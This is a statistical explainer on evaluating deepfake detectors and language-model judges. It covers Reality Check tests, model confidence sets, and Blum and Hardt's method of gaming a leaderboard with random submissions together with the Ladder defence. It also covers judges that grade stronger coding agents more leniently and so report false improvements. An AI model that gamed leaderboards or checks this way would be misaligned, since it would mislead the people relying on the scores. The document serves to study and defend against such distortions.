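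Dolhansky and colleagues also found that submissions that scored well on the public test tended to score well on the hidden test, and that those that scored well on actor clips tended to score well on internet clips. The contest was therefore much better at separating strong detectors from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones.

More recent contests have tested detectors on newer fakes. The top teams in the *Inclusion 2024 Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* had high AUCs but unsatisfactory hit rates when few false alarms were allowed. This is a serious weakness for anyone screening uploads, since fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake, according to Dolhansky and colleagues. At one in a million, a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise about 11,000 false alarms for every fake it caught.

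*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest with 337 participants and 57 final submissions, which tested detectors on degraded images. The organisers released the public test only 24 hours before the end and allowed one submission on it. They then ran the leading models on a private test set. The paper reports no major changes in rank between the two tests, which is good evidence that the leading models were not tuned to the public one. It is weaker evidence of how these detectors would handle an entirely new kind of fake.

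### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced a test of whether the best of many entrants really beats an established benchmark. Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions. White's null model is that even the best entrant is no better than the benchmark. He developed the test for economic and financial forecasts, but it works like this for detectors:

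1. On each video, subtract the entrant's loss from the benchmark's. A positive difference means that the entrant did better.
2. Average each entrant's differences over all n videos, and note the largest average.
3. Draw n videos at random with replacement, keeping all the entrants' differences on each drawn video together. Work out the new averages.
4. From each new average, subtract the same entrant's average from step 2, and note the largest result. This recentring makes every entrant exactly as good as the benchmark, so whatever lead remains is luck.
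5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest recentred average is at least as large as the one in step 2.

This test concerns only the winner, unlike the bootstrap of a whole fund ranking. White redraws blocks of consecutive observations because economic data from neighbouring periods are related. The actor half of the hidden deepfake test had about 5,000 clips of 260 people, so the equivalent there is to redraw people, keeping all of each person's clips together.

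Suppose 50 detectors each judge 1,000 videos, and the best beats the benchmark by 0.035. If its per-video differences from the benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.5, the lead is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.013 for a detector chosen in advance. If no detector had a real advantage and the 50 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would show a lead this large would be 0.49. But the comparisons are not independent, because the benchmark's luck on these videos affects all of them. If this makes the differences correlate at 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.21. The Reality Check takes the correlation from the data.

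### Hopeless entrants and close rivals

White's recentring treats every entrant as if it were as good as the benchmark, including those that are obviously much worse. Adding 500 very poor detectors with equally variable losses to the 50 in the example raises the p-value from about 0.21 to 0.47, although the leading detector's results are unchanged. Someone could therefore hide a good detector's success by adding bad ones.

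Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement makes two changes. It divides each average difference by its standard error, as the fund studies did with alpha. It also stops recentring entrants that are clearly worse than the benchmark, meaning more than √(2 ln(ln n)) standard errors behind. With 1,000 videos, the limit is about two standard errors. These entrants keep their poor averages in every redraw and rarely come first, so the p-value in the example would stay near 0.21. The second change would have mattered in the deepfake contest if the benchmark had been a constant answer of 50%, since 40% of the submissions did worse than that.

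These tests need a benchmark and only show whether any entrant beats it. In 2011, Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published a method that doesn't need a benchmark, the Model Confidence Set. It starts with all the entrants and uses a bootstrap to test whether they could be equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the weakest performer and tests the rest again, until the remaining entrants could plausibly be equally good.

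At the 5% level, the final set contains the truly best entrant in at least 95% of large tests. It may also contain worse entrants that the data can't rule out, so a small or noisy test usually leaves many entrants in the set. A related approach gives each entrant a set of plausible ranks instead. If the assumptions about luck in the previous example are roughly right, a Model Confidence Set for the deepfake contest would probably include several of the top five.

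A full check would require each detector's loss on every clip, but Kaggle's public records contain only total scores. Dolhansky and colleagues released the actor half of the hidden test and linked to several of the winners' code, so a researcher could rerun those detectors on about 5,000 clips, but not on the internet clips that proved so important. All three methods also rely on redrawing the test, so they can underestimate luck if the log losses contain only a handful of extreme errors.

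### What a leaderboard reveals

The Reality Check and its successors assume that the entries don't depend on the test items. If a researcher tries 50 detectors and includes them all, the test accounts for the search. But if the researcher then uses the 50 scores to build a 51st detector, the redraws treat it as fixed from the start, even though different videos would have produced different scores and so a different detector.

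Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much an entrant can gain from this without any skill at all:

1. Submit many sets of random real-or-fake answers.
2. Keep the sets that the leaderboard marks as more than 50% correct.
3. For each item, submit the majority answer among the sets that were kept.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. The table gives approximate public accuracies, calculated with a normal curve, for a test of 4,000 items. On fresh items, every strategy would score 50%.

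| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 52.4% | 57.9% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |

The gain from picking the best of k fixed submissions grows roughly with √(ln(k)/n), while the gain from the attack grows with √(k/n). The average participant in the deepfake contest made about 17 submissions, too few for even a deliberate attack of this kind to gain much, although some may have made many more.

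Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, limits what each new submission reveals. The leaderboard stores the participant's best loss so far. If a new submission improves on it by more than a set step, the leaderboard shows the new loss, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old one. With losses between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.02, a participant can see only about 50 improvements, however many models they submit. Small chance gains usually stay hidden, so participants have little opportunity to use them in later submissions.

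They prove that the error in the best displayed score grows at most with (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it rises very slowly with the number of submissions. The right step can be hard to choose in advance, so they also offer a version that sets it to one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. They call this test a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated use and the submissions may depend on earlier scores.

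Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. On the private data, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple comparisons. The Ladder therefore did little harm in a contest with few signs of tuning. It also resisted their attack with random submissions, which made scores on the ordinary leaderboard badly misleading.

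A participant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account has its own record of improvements. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder's guarantee also requires losses with a fixed maximum, so a contest scored by log loss would have to cap each loss.

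### Evidence from other reused tests

Ordinary participants try to build good models rather than attack the leaderboard, and their tuning seems to do much less harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. Most of these contests split their items at random between the two tests, so both tests had similar kinds of items, and tuning to the public test should show up as a gap between the scores.

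They found little sign of such gaps. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. Five contests had larger differences, but four had very small or effectively small tests and the fifth had not split its items randomly. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps were usually below 1 point. One contest, about predicting how people vote, drew 35,247 submissions, slightly more than the deepfake challenge, and its public and private scores agreed closely. However, its public test was about 60 times as large as the deepfake challenge's, which left much less room for tuning submissions to it.

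Roelofs and colleagues used another null model to test whether even small gaps were more than luck. They took a submission's total number of mistakes on the whole test and calculated how a random split would divide them between the two parts. Many contests had more large gaps than this model predicts, especially among top submissions. That may indicate mild tuning, but similar submissions would also produce clusters of large gaps, because they all benefit from the same lucky split.

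Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against tuning, more than twice the size of the public deepfake test. They also warn that large changes in rank can be pure noise when many entrants have nearly equal scores. The deepfake ranking by itself is therefore weak evidence of tuning. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that changes in the kind of data may be a more pressing problem than test reuse, and the much higher losses on internet clips are consistent with this.

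Reusing a test set may do so little harm partly because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the agreement formula used for the radiologists, their errors correlate at about 0.6.

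If a new model gives nearly the same answers as an old one, it has few chances to beat the old one by luck. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on 50,000 images with a 95% probability that every score is within 1 point of the model's skill. The standard calculation guarantees this for 257,397 models that do not depend on the test. Allowing for similarity between models raises the number about fourfold.

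Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who use a test only to check for clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

Similarity between detectors may have limited the effects of tuning in the deepfake contest too. At least three of the top five used EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks, and the contest gave everyone the same training videos. If the detectors' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the luckiest detector would be expected to beat an equally good group by about 1.3 points instead of 2. But similar detectors are more likely to fail together on unfamiliar material, and all five winners had losses close to 0.69 on the internet clips.

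## Ranking language models as judges on a common benchmark

The deepfake detectors did much worse on a new kind of video. A language model judge can likewise encounter unfamiliar material whenever it grades a different system, even if the test questions stay the same. If its error rate depends on which system it is grading, its ranking of those systems will partly reflect its own errors. Li (2026) measured this dependence in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* by giving the same judges work from many AI agents.

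### Three judges and 35 coding agents

The main experiment uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports (issues) from software projects. An AI agent tries to fix each issue by writing a patch, a change to the code, and the project's tests show whether the patch works. Li collected the public patches of 35 agents for the same 250 issues. All 35 use mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work on code, and they differ mainly in the model and its settings. Each judge saw the issue and the patch but not the test results, and had to say whether the patch resolved the issue.

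Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through. The main analysis therefore covers the other three judges and the 8,743 patches that all three judged. Li recorded most of the hypotheses and decision rules before sending the main requests, but the repository is private, so outsiders can't verify the dates. Some predictions failed. For example, showing judges the agent's closing message did not make them accept more failed patches.

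A hit here means rejecting a patch that fails the tests, and a false alarm means rejecting one that passes. The table gives each judge's median rates across the 35 agents.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Lowest and highest hit rate for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 9.6% | 5.0% and 92.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.0% | 13.1% | 10.0% and 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% | 22.2% | 31.0% and 98.0% |

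The ranking of the judges depends on the benchmark. On code, GPT-6 Sol's two rates are about 38 points apart, compared with 25 for Gemini and 21 for GPT-5 mini, which suggests it was the best judge of the three. Li also tested the judges on τ-bench, a set of conversational customer-service tasks, and there GPT-6 Sol had the smallest gap, at 14 points. The gap was about 24 points for both Gemini and GPT-5 mini, and 47 for Claude Opus 5.5.

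GPT-6 Sol also reversed the order of the two agents in the τ-bench shopping tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put it 17.8 points higher, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The likely reason is a rule that agents should not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The ground truth depends only on the final state of the shop's database, so breaking the rule does not in itself count as failure. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in almost a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, and in none of its explanations for rejecting GPT-4o's. More test items would not have corrected the reversal, because the judge used a different standard of success from the one behind the ground truth.

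### Testing whether errors depend on the agent

The wide ranges in the table do not prove that a judge treats agents differently. Agents fail on different issues, and some failures may be hard to spot whoever wrote the patch. Li's test allows for this:

1. For each issue, separate the patches that pass the tests from those that fail.
2. Within each of these groups, shuffle the judge's verdicts among the agents.
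3. Work out how much the agents' acceptance rates vary after the shuffle.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times, and compare the results with the variation in the real data.

If a judge's errors depended only on the issue and on whether the patch works, the real data would look like one more shuffle. For all three judges, the variation in the real data was larger than in any shuffle, which gives a p-value of 1/10,000.

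Judges were also more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from an agent that solved more issues overall. Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failures on the same issues. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' extra leniency averaged 0.82. After the same adjustment for issue, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling working patches from failed ones when the agent was strong.

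A follow-up with eight agents labelled as using OpenHands, a different program for coding agents, gave an average correlation of 0.94. Of the 40,320 ways to order eight agents by success rate, only four produce a correlation at least this strong in either direction. The follow-up shows that the pattern extends beyond one family of agents, but it used the same 250 issues and three judges, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

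Faulty tests could create a similar pattern if they failed good patches more often for strong agents. Li therefore asked GPT-5.5 to review a sample of patches without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted. The share it disputed was unrelated to the agent's success rate, which counts against faulty tests as the explanation. But GPT-5.5 may share the judges' weaknesses, and no human reviewer had yet labelled the patches.

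### How a lenient judge creates an improvement

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Let p be the share of an agent's patches that work, a the share of working patches that the judge accepts, and f the share of failed patches that it accepts. The judged success rate is

q = a·p + f·(1 − p)

If a and f are the same for both versions, the judged difference is (a − f) times the true one. With a = 0.88 and f = 0.55, a real improvement of 5 points would still appear as an improvement, but of only 1.65 points.

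Now suppose both versions succeed on 60% of issues, but f rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the new version's failures look more convincing. The judged success rate rises from 74.8% to 78.8%, a 4-point improvement that doesn't exist. Adding more items of the same kind would only make this false improvement look more certain.

Li used each of the three judges to compare 20 pairs of old and new versions, for 60 comparisons in total. In eight of them, the judge's verdicts showed a significant improvement that the test results did not establish. In three others, the tests established an improvement that the verdicts did not. For one change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a higher-effort successor, the tests showed a difference of −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to 4.4), while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed an improvement of 9.6 points (3.2 to 16.0).

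A simulated judge with similar accuracy, but whose errors did not depend on the agent, disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of comparisons. Such a judge understates real differences between agents and misses many of them. The real judges are more lenient towards stronger agents, which offsets some of this understatement. Their leniency can therefore help them detect true improvements, but it can also lead them to report false ones.

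A common remedy is to measure a and f on labelled work from the old version, then use them to correct the new version's score:

estimated p = (q − f) / (a − f)

In the example, this gives (0.788 − 0.55)/0.33, or 72%. The correction turns a false improvement of 4 points into one of 12 because it divides the change in the judge's behaviour by the small gap between a and f. In Li's data, correcting the scores this way made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5.

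Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found the same weakness in simulations of four agents. Even with the exact average error rates for the calibration data, the correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Their alternative starts by predicting success on every item from the judge's verdict and features of the agent's work. People then label a random sample. For each labelled item, the method subtracts the prediction from the label, divides the difference by the item's chance of selection, and adds the result to the prediction. The average over all items is unbiased under random selection, however the judge treats different agents. Each agent's estimate had an average error below 0.3 points.

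Fresh labels solve the bias problem, but adding a judge's verdicts to them may improve precision only a little. In Li's data, 80 issues with test results for both versions gave an interval 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the judge's verdicts on all the issues narrowed it to 14.2 points.

### Comparisons that share agents and tasks

The 60 comparisons are not independent, because they use the same 250 issues and the same three judges, and some agents appear in two pairs. GPT-5.1, for instance, is the new version in one pair and the old version in the next. If the issues happen to suit it, the first difference goes up and the second goes down.

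Li's bootstrap keeps these links because each of its 2,000 draws samples issues with replacement and uses the same issues for every agent, pair and judge, much as Fama and French used the same months for every fund. The average error across all 60 comparisons was 2.8 points in favour of the new version, with an interval of 1.6 to 4.2.

One of the preregistered tests did not account for these links. It counted the comparisons in which the judge's errors significantly favoured one of the agents, then used the binomial distribution, which assumes the comparisons are independent, to check whether the count was higher than a 5% rate would produce. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks labelled by human experts, the count was 10 out of 90 (p = 0.015). But the 90 comparisons came from 15 evaluators and only four agents, and eight of the ten significant results involved the same agent, Llama 3.3.

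With 90 independent comparisons, we would expect 4.5 significant results by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of results would raise the standard deviation to 4.8. The ten significant results would then be 1.1 standard deviations above the expected number instead of 2.7.

Li reported the binomial test as planned but relied on simulations that shuffle the verdicts and repeat the whole count. On AgentRewardBench, both methods happened to give a p-value of 0.015. On the coding tasks, 32 of 60 comparisons (53%) were significant, compared with an average of about 1% in the shuffled data. Dependence between comparisons could not plausibly explain that difference.

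### Noise from the items and from the answers

Li's analysis used one verdict from each judge on each patch. When asked again later, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict 88.5% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 90.5% and Gemini 92.4%. This inconsistency is answer noise, which is distinct from item noise, the luck of which items were drawn. Some verdicts may have changed because the model providers changed something between the two requests.

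With d_i as the difference between two judges' scores on item i, and d̄ as its average over n items, Miller's paired standard error is

√( Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

For items in related groups, the clustered version first adds up the deviations within each group and only then squares them:

(1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (sum of d_i − d̄ within the group)² )

In the inner sum, deviations with the same sign add up, while unrelated ones tend to cancel. If every item appeared twice with the same result, the clustered standard error would be about √2 times the ordinary one, because there would be only half as many independent items. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one.

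For K answers to each item, the variance of the average score is

(item variance + answer variance / K) / n

The researcher should average the K answers to each item before calculating the standard error from those n averages. Treating each answer as a separate item would make the test look more precise than it is.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the paired calculation to every pair of models on many tests, using millions of answers to individual questions. Pairing cancels most of the item noise but none of the answer noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each question about a thousand times, and answer noise was about twice as large as item noise in comparisons of two models.

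Wang also found that the total noise in a comparison is predictable. The standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to that of a single model's score. A reader can therefore judge roughly whether a published gap is significant without the individual answers. The total does not always show whether answer noise or item noise is larger. On the coding test CRUXEval, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

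Wang measured how often models answered correctly and didn't test judges, but his reasoning still gives a simple way to estimate a judge's answer noise. If the same judge grades the items twice, item difficulty cancels out, and the difference between the two runs has twice the answer variance. GPT-5 mini changed 11.5% of its verdicts, so its answer variance is about 0.0575.

An example with two judges shows when repeats stop helping. Each judge has this answer variance, 0.0575, and an accuracy of 75%. The total variance of a single answer is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the item variance is 0.1875 − 0.0575 = 0.13. If the judges' average scores on each item have a correlation of 0.9, the item variance of their difference is 2 × 0.13 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.026, and the answer variance is 2 × 0.0575 = 0.115. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a test of 250 items.

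| Answers per item | One judge's accuracy | Difference between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Collecting repeated answers to each item reduces the noise in a single judge's score only a little, because most of that noise comes from the items. Repeats improve the comparison between judges much more, but going from 8 to 16 answers per item reduces the standard error of the comparison by only 0.1 points.

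New items are still better than repeats if both cost the same. Doubling the test to 500 items, with one answer each, would reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.7 points, compared with 1.8 for asking every question twice. But a new item usually needs a label. If labelling an item costs c times as much as getting one answer from both judges, the most precise result for a given budget comes from about

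√( c × answer variance / item variance )

answers per item. With c = 10, this is about seven for the comparison. For one judge's score, if a label costs ten times as much as one of its answers, it is about two.

### Labels from the same annotators

These calculations assume that the ground-truth labels are correct. When people provide the labels, their disagreements add more noise. On AgentRewardBench, two experts gave the same label to 89.3% of the 84 test attempts that both examined.

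Usually a few annotators label many items each, so one person's habits affect many labels. Disagreements between annotators therefore matter more than they would if every item had a different annotator. When two judges are compared, these habits matter only on items where the judges disagree, because the label then determines which judge gets the point. An annotator who accepts borderline work will keep giving those points to the more lenient judge.

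Suppose ten annotators label 100 items each, and two equally accurate judges disagree on 20% of the items. On those items, the average annotator agrees with each judge half the time, but this share varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An annotator one standard deviation from the average agrees with one judge on 65% of them and with the other on 35%. On all of that annotator's items, the first judge therefore scores 0.2 × 30, or 6, percentage points higher.

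Averaged over ten annotators, these habits contribute 6/√10, or 1.9 points, to the standard error. The ordinary calculation, which treats all 1,000 items as independent, gives 1.4 points. Combining the two gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. With 10,000 items and the same ten annotators, the ordinary figure would fall to 0.4 points, but the true standard error would still be about 1.9.

A researcher can allow for this by treating each annotator as a group in the clustered formula, or by resampling annotators, each with all their labels, in the bootstrap. Both methods give only rough estimates with ten annotators. Spreading the same labelling work over more annotators is a better use of money than asking the same ten for more labels.

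### Detectors that need training first

The bootstrap can miss another source of luck when an evaluator learns its task from labelled examples. A different training set or random starting point would have produced a different evaluator, but every redraw of the test items uses the same one.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared two ways of detecting wrong answers to mathematics problems. In the first, a language model judged its own answer, and its suspicion score came from the probability it gave to the verdict "YES". The second used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity as it made that judgement. They tested three models on two sets of problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

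Their bootstrap redraws the test items and recomputes both methods' results on each draw, but it keeps the trained probe fixed. They separately report that, across random starting points for training, the AUC of individual probes had a standard deviation between 0.003 and 0.014.

Variation between training runs can matter when a lead is small. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, the probe's AUC was 0.030 higher than the judge's, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.063, which implies a standard error of about 0.016. The final probe averages the scores of five training runs. If each run's AUC varied by 0.014, averaging might reduce that variation to about 0.006. Adding this to the noise from the test items would widen the interval to roughly −0.003 to 0.063, which includes zero. For Llama 3.1 on the same problems, the lead was 0.116, so an adjustment of this size would hardly matter.

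Even this adjustment does not account for the choice of training examples. A bootstrap of the whole process would redraw the training items, reselect the internal signals, retrain the probe, and test it on redrawn test items. Gulati and Wunder did not do this, and they note that their intervals apply only to the probes they trained.

Neither kind of bootstrap accounts for a change of task. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on problems from the second set. The untrained judge beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the permitted answer length also differed between the two sets, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop.

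The ranking of methods also depends on the score used. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the judge had a slightly higher AUC than the probe, 0.873 against 0.858. But if a person could check only the most suspicious 5% of answers, the probe would find 40% of the errors and the judge 31%. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, the AUC depends only on the share of errors found, averaged over every possible share of answers checked. It therefore gives as much weight to the result when 80% of answers are checked as when 5% are.

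### Sets of plausible ranks

With all these sources of noise, a list from first to last often claims more than the data can support. Ameur and colleagues recommend giving each system a set of plausible ranks instead, building on statistical work by Klein and colleagues (2020) and Mogstad and colleagues (2024), among others. The method starts by testing every pair, with a correction that keeps the chance of even one false claim below a limit such as 5%. For K systems, the plausible ranks of system A then run from

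1 + (the number of systems shown to be better than A)

to

K − (the number of systems shown to be worse than A)

If five judges have accuracies of 82%, 80%, 79%, 74% and 70% on the 250-item test above, there are ten pairs to compare. A simple correction for ten comparisons requires a p-value below 0.005 for each pair, which means a gap of at least 2.81 standard errors. Using the table's standard errors for every pair, that gap is 6.7 points with one answer per item and 4.2 points with four.

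| Judge | Accuracy | Plausible ranks, one answer | Plausible ranks, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 80% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 79% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 74% | 2 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| E | 70% | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

The extra answers separate the top three from the bottom two, but they don't show which of those three is best. A buyer could reasonably choose the cheapest of the three, even though A is first in the plain ranking.

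Redrawing the items many times and counting how often judge A comes first can be misleading when judges are nearly equal. If two judges have exactly the same skill and one happens to lead by one standard error, it will stay ahead in about 84% of the redraws, because the redraws centre on the observed lead.

Rank sets are reliable only if the statistical tests used to build them are. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false claim of a difference in 18.8% of simulations. Comparing the systems by whole repositories reduced this to 3.5%. Li's bootstrap resamples individual issues rather than repositories, so its intervals may be somewhat too narrow if issues from the same repository produce similar results.

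A second version of the method allows for a biased judge. It gives each system an interval wide enough to cover the possible bias as well as chance, and ranks one system above another only if their intervals don't overlap. In simulations with intervals shifted up or down by 2.5 points, the resulting ranges of possible ranks always contained every system's true rank. Ranges built from the middle of each interval contained them all in only 3.7% of cases. The researcher has to justify the limit on the bias with outside evidence, such as human labels, because the judge's own verdicts can't provide it.

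### Reliability is not accuracy

Researchers sometimes try to avoid the cost of human labels by measuring a judge's consistency instead, which is easy to do, but a judge can be consistently wrong. In Li's study, Gemini repeated its verdicts more often than the other two judges, yet it typically accepted about two-thirds of the failed patches.

Some reliability coefficients do not even measure the judge's consistency. One of them is KR-20, which psychologists developed for tests with right-or-wrong items. For a judge that marks answers against a checklist of K points, it is approximately

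K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r)

where r is the average correlation between the verdicts on different points. It is high when answers that satisfy one point also tend to satisfy the others. That depends heavily on the answers: a mixture of excellent and terrible ones gives a high value, while a set of similar ones gives a low value.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have received almost the same mediocre coefficient. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality.

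An inaccurate judge can also get a high coefficient, because errors that it repeats throughout an answer look like real differences between answers. For example, if a judge approves every point in long answers and rejects every point in short ones, its verdicts on different points agree perfectly and KR-20 is 1, even if length is unrelated to quality.

Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, to show how much of it comes from the answers. This requires labels, which can also be used to measure the judge's errors directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly approved 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a sensible first step.

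## Nine AI judges that make the same mistakes

Teams that don't trust a single AI judge often ask several and take a majority vote. This works best when the judges err on different items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far this condition holds for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as ground truth.

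### About two effective votes

On MNLI, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for effective sample size gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

so the nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. Five of them already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would provide 2.56. The figures for SNLI and AlphaNLI are 2.35 and 2.48.

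Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors overlap more, which lowered the figure to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

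If judges with these error rates were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one item in 25,000. Kohli's nine were all wrong on 51 of 1,000. They gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

### What independent judges would have scored

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items. To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli built a null model that allows for some items being harder than others:

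1. Sort the items into three equal bands by how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. Within each band, record how often each judge gives each verdict for each correct label.
3. For every item, draw a verdict for each judge at those frequencies, independently of the other judges.
4. Take the majority vote and check it against the ground truth. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 points more often than the real one. It did so well because when independent judges are wrong, they often choose different wrong labels, so the correct label can win with only four of the nine votes. The gap was 14.0 points on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI.

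Kohli checked the overlap with a permutation test, shuffling each judge's errors among the items within each band, separately for every judge. This keeps each judge's error rate in each band but breaks any other link between the judges. After shuffling, the average correlation was 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.005. None of the 10,000 shuffles came near the real value of 0.391.

### Shared difficulty or shared error

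The permutation test shows that three bands of difficulty cannot explain the overlap, but items within a band can still differ greatly in difficulty. On MNLI, difficulty accounts for 6.8% of the gap between the real and the independent panel with three bands, and 13.5% with ten. Across the datasets, 66% to 87% of the gap remains unexplained with ten bands. Finer bands would not solve the problem, because Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, and an item that people find easy may still be hard for language models.

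To show how much this matters, a different null model gives each item its own error rate, which is the same for all nine judges, and has the judges err independently at that rate. The rates average 32.5% and follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) with a standard deviation of 29 points, which produces a correlation of 0.391 between any two judges' errors. The table compares this model with the real judges and with a model in which every item is equally hard.

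| Out of 1,000 items | Equally hard items | Items of varying difficulty | Kohli's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 29 | 288 | 290 |
| All nine wrong | 0.04 | 47 | 51 |

A statistical model in which items vary in difficulty reproduces both counts almost exactly, although it uses only the average error rate and the average correlation from Kohli's data. The 51 shared failures are therefore not separate evidence that the judges share blind spots. But the model gets this result by including items that mislead nearly every judge, and whether to call those items difficult or a shared blind spot is partly a matter of definition.

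*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a much larger comparison, with 349 models answering one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 answering another. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies.

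Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a null model that includes the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also proved that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model with enough hidden properties of the questions makes the AI models look independent.

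However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, because any question all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation between these models reappeared as the team added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide which causes of agreement the null model should explain, and to report results for several reasonable null models.

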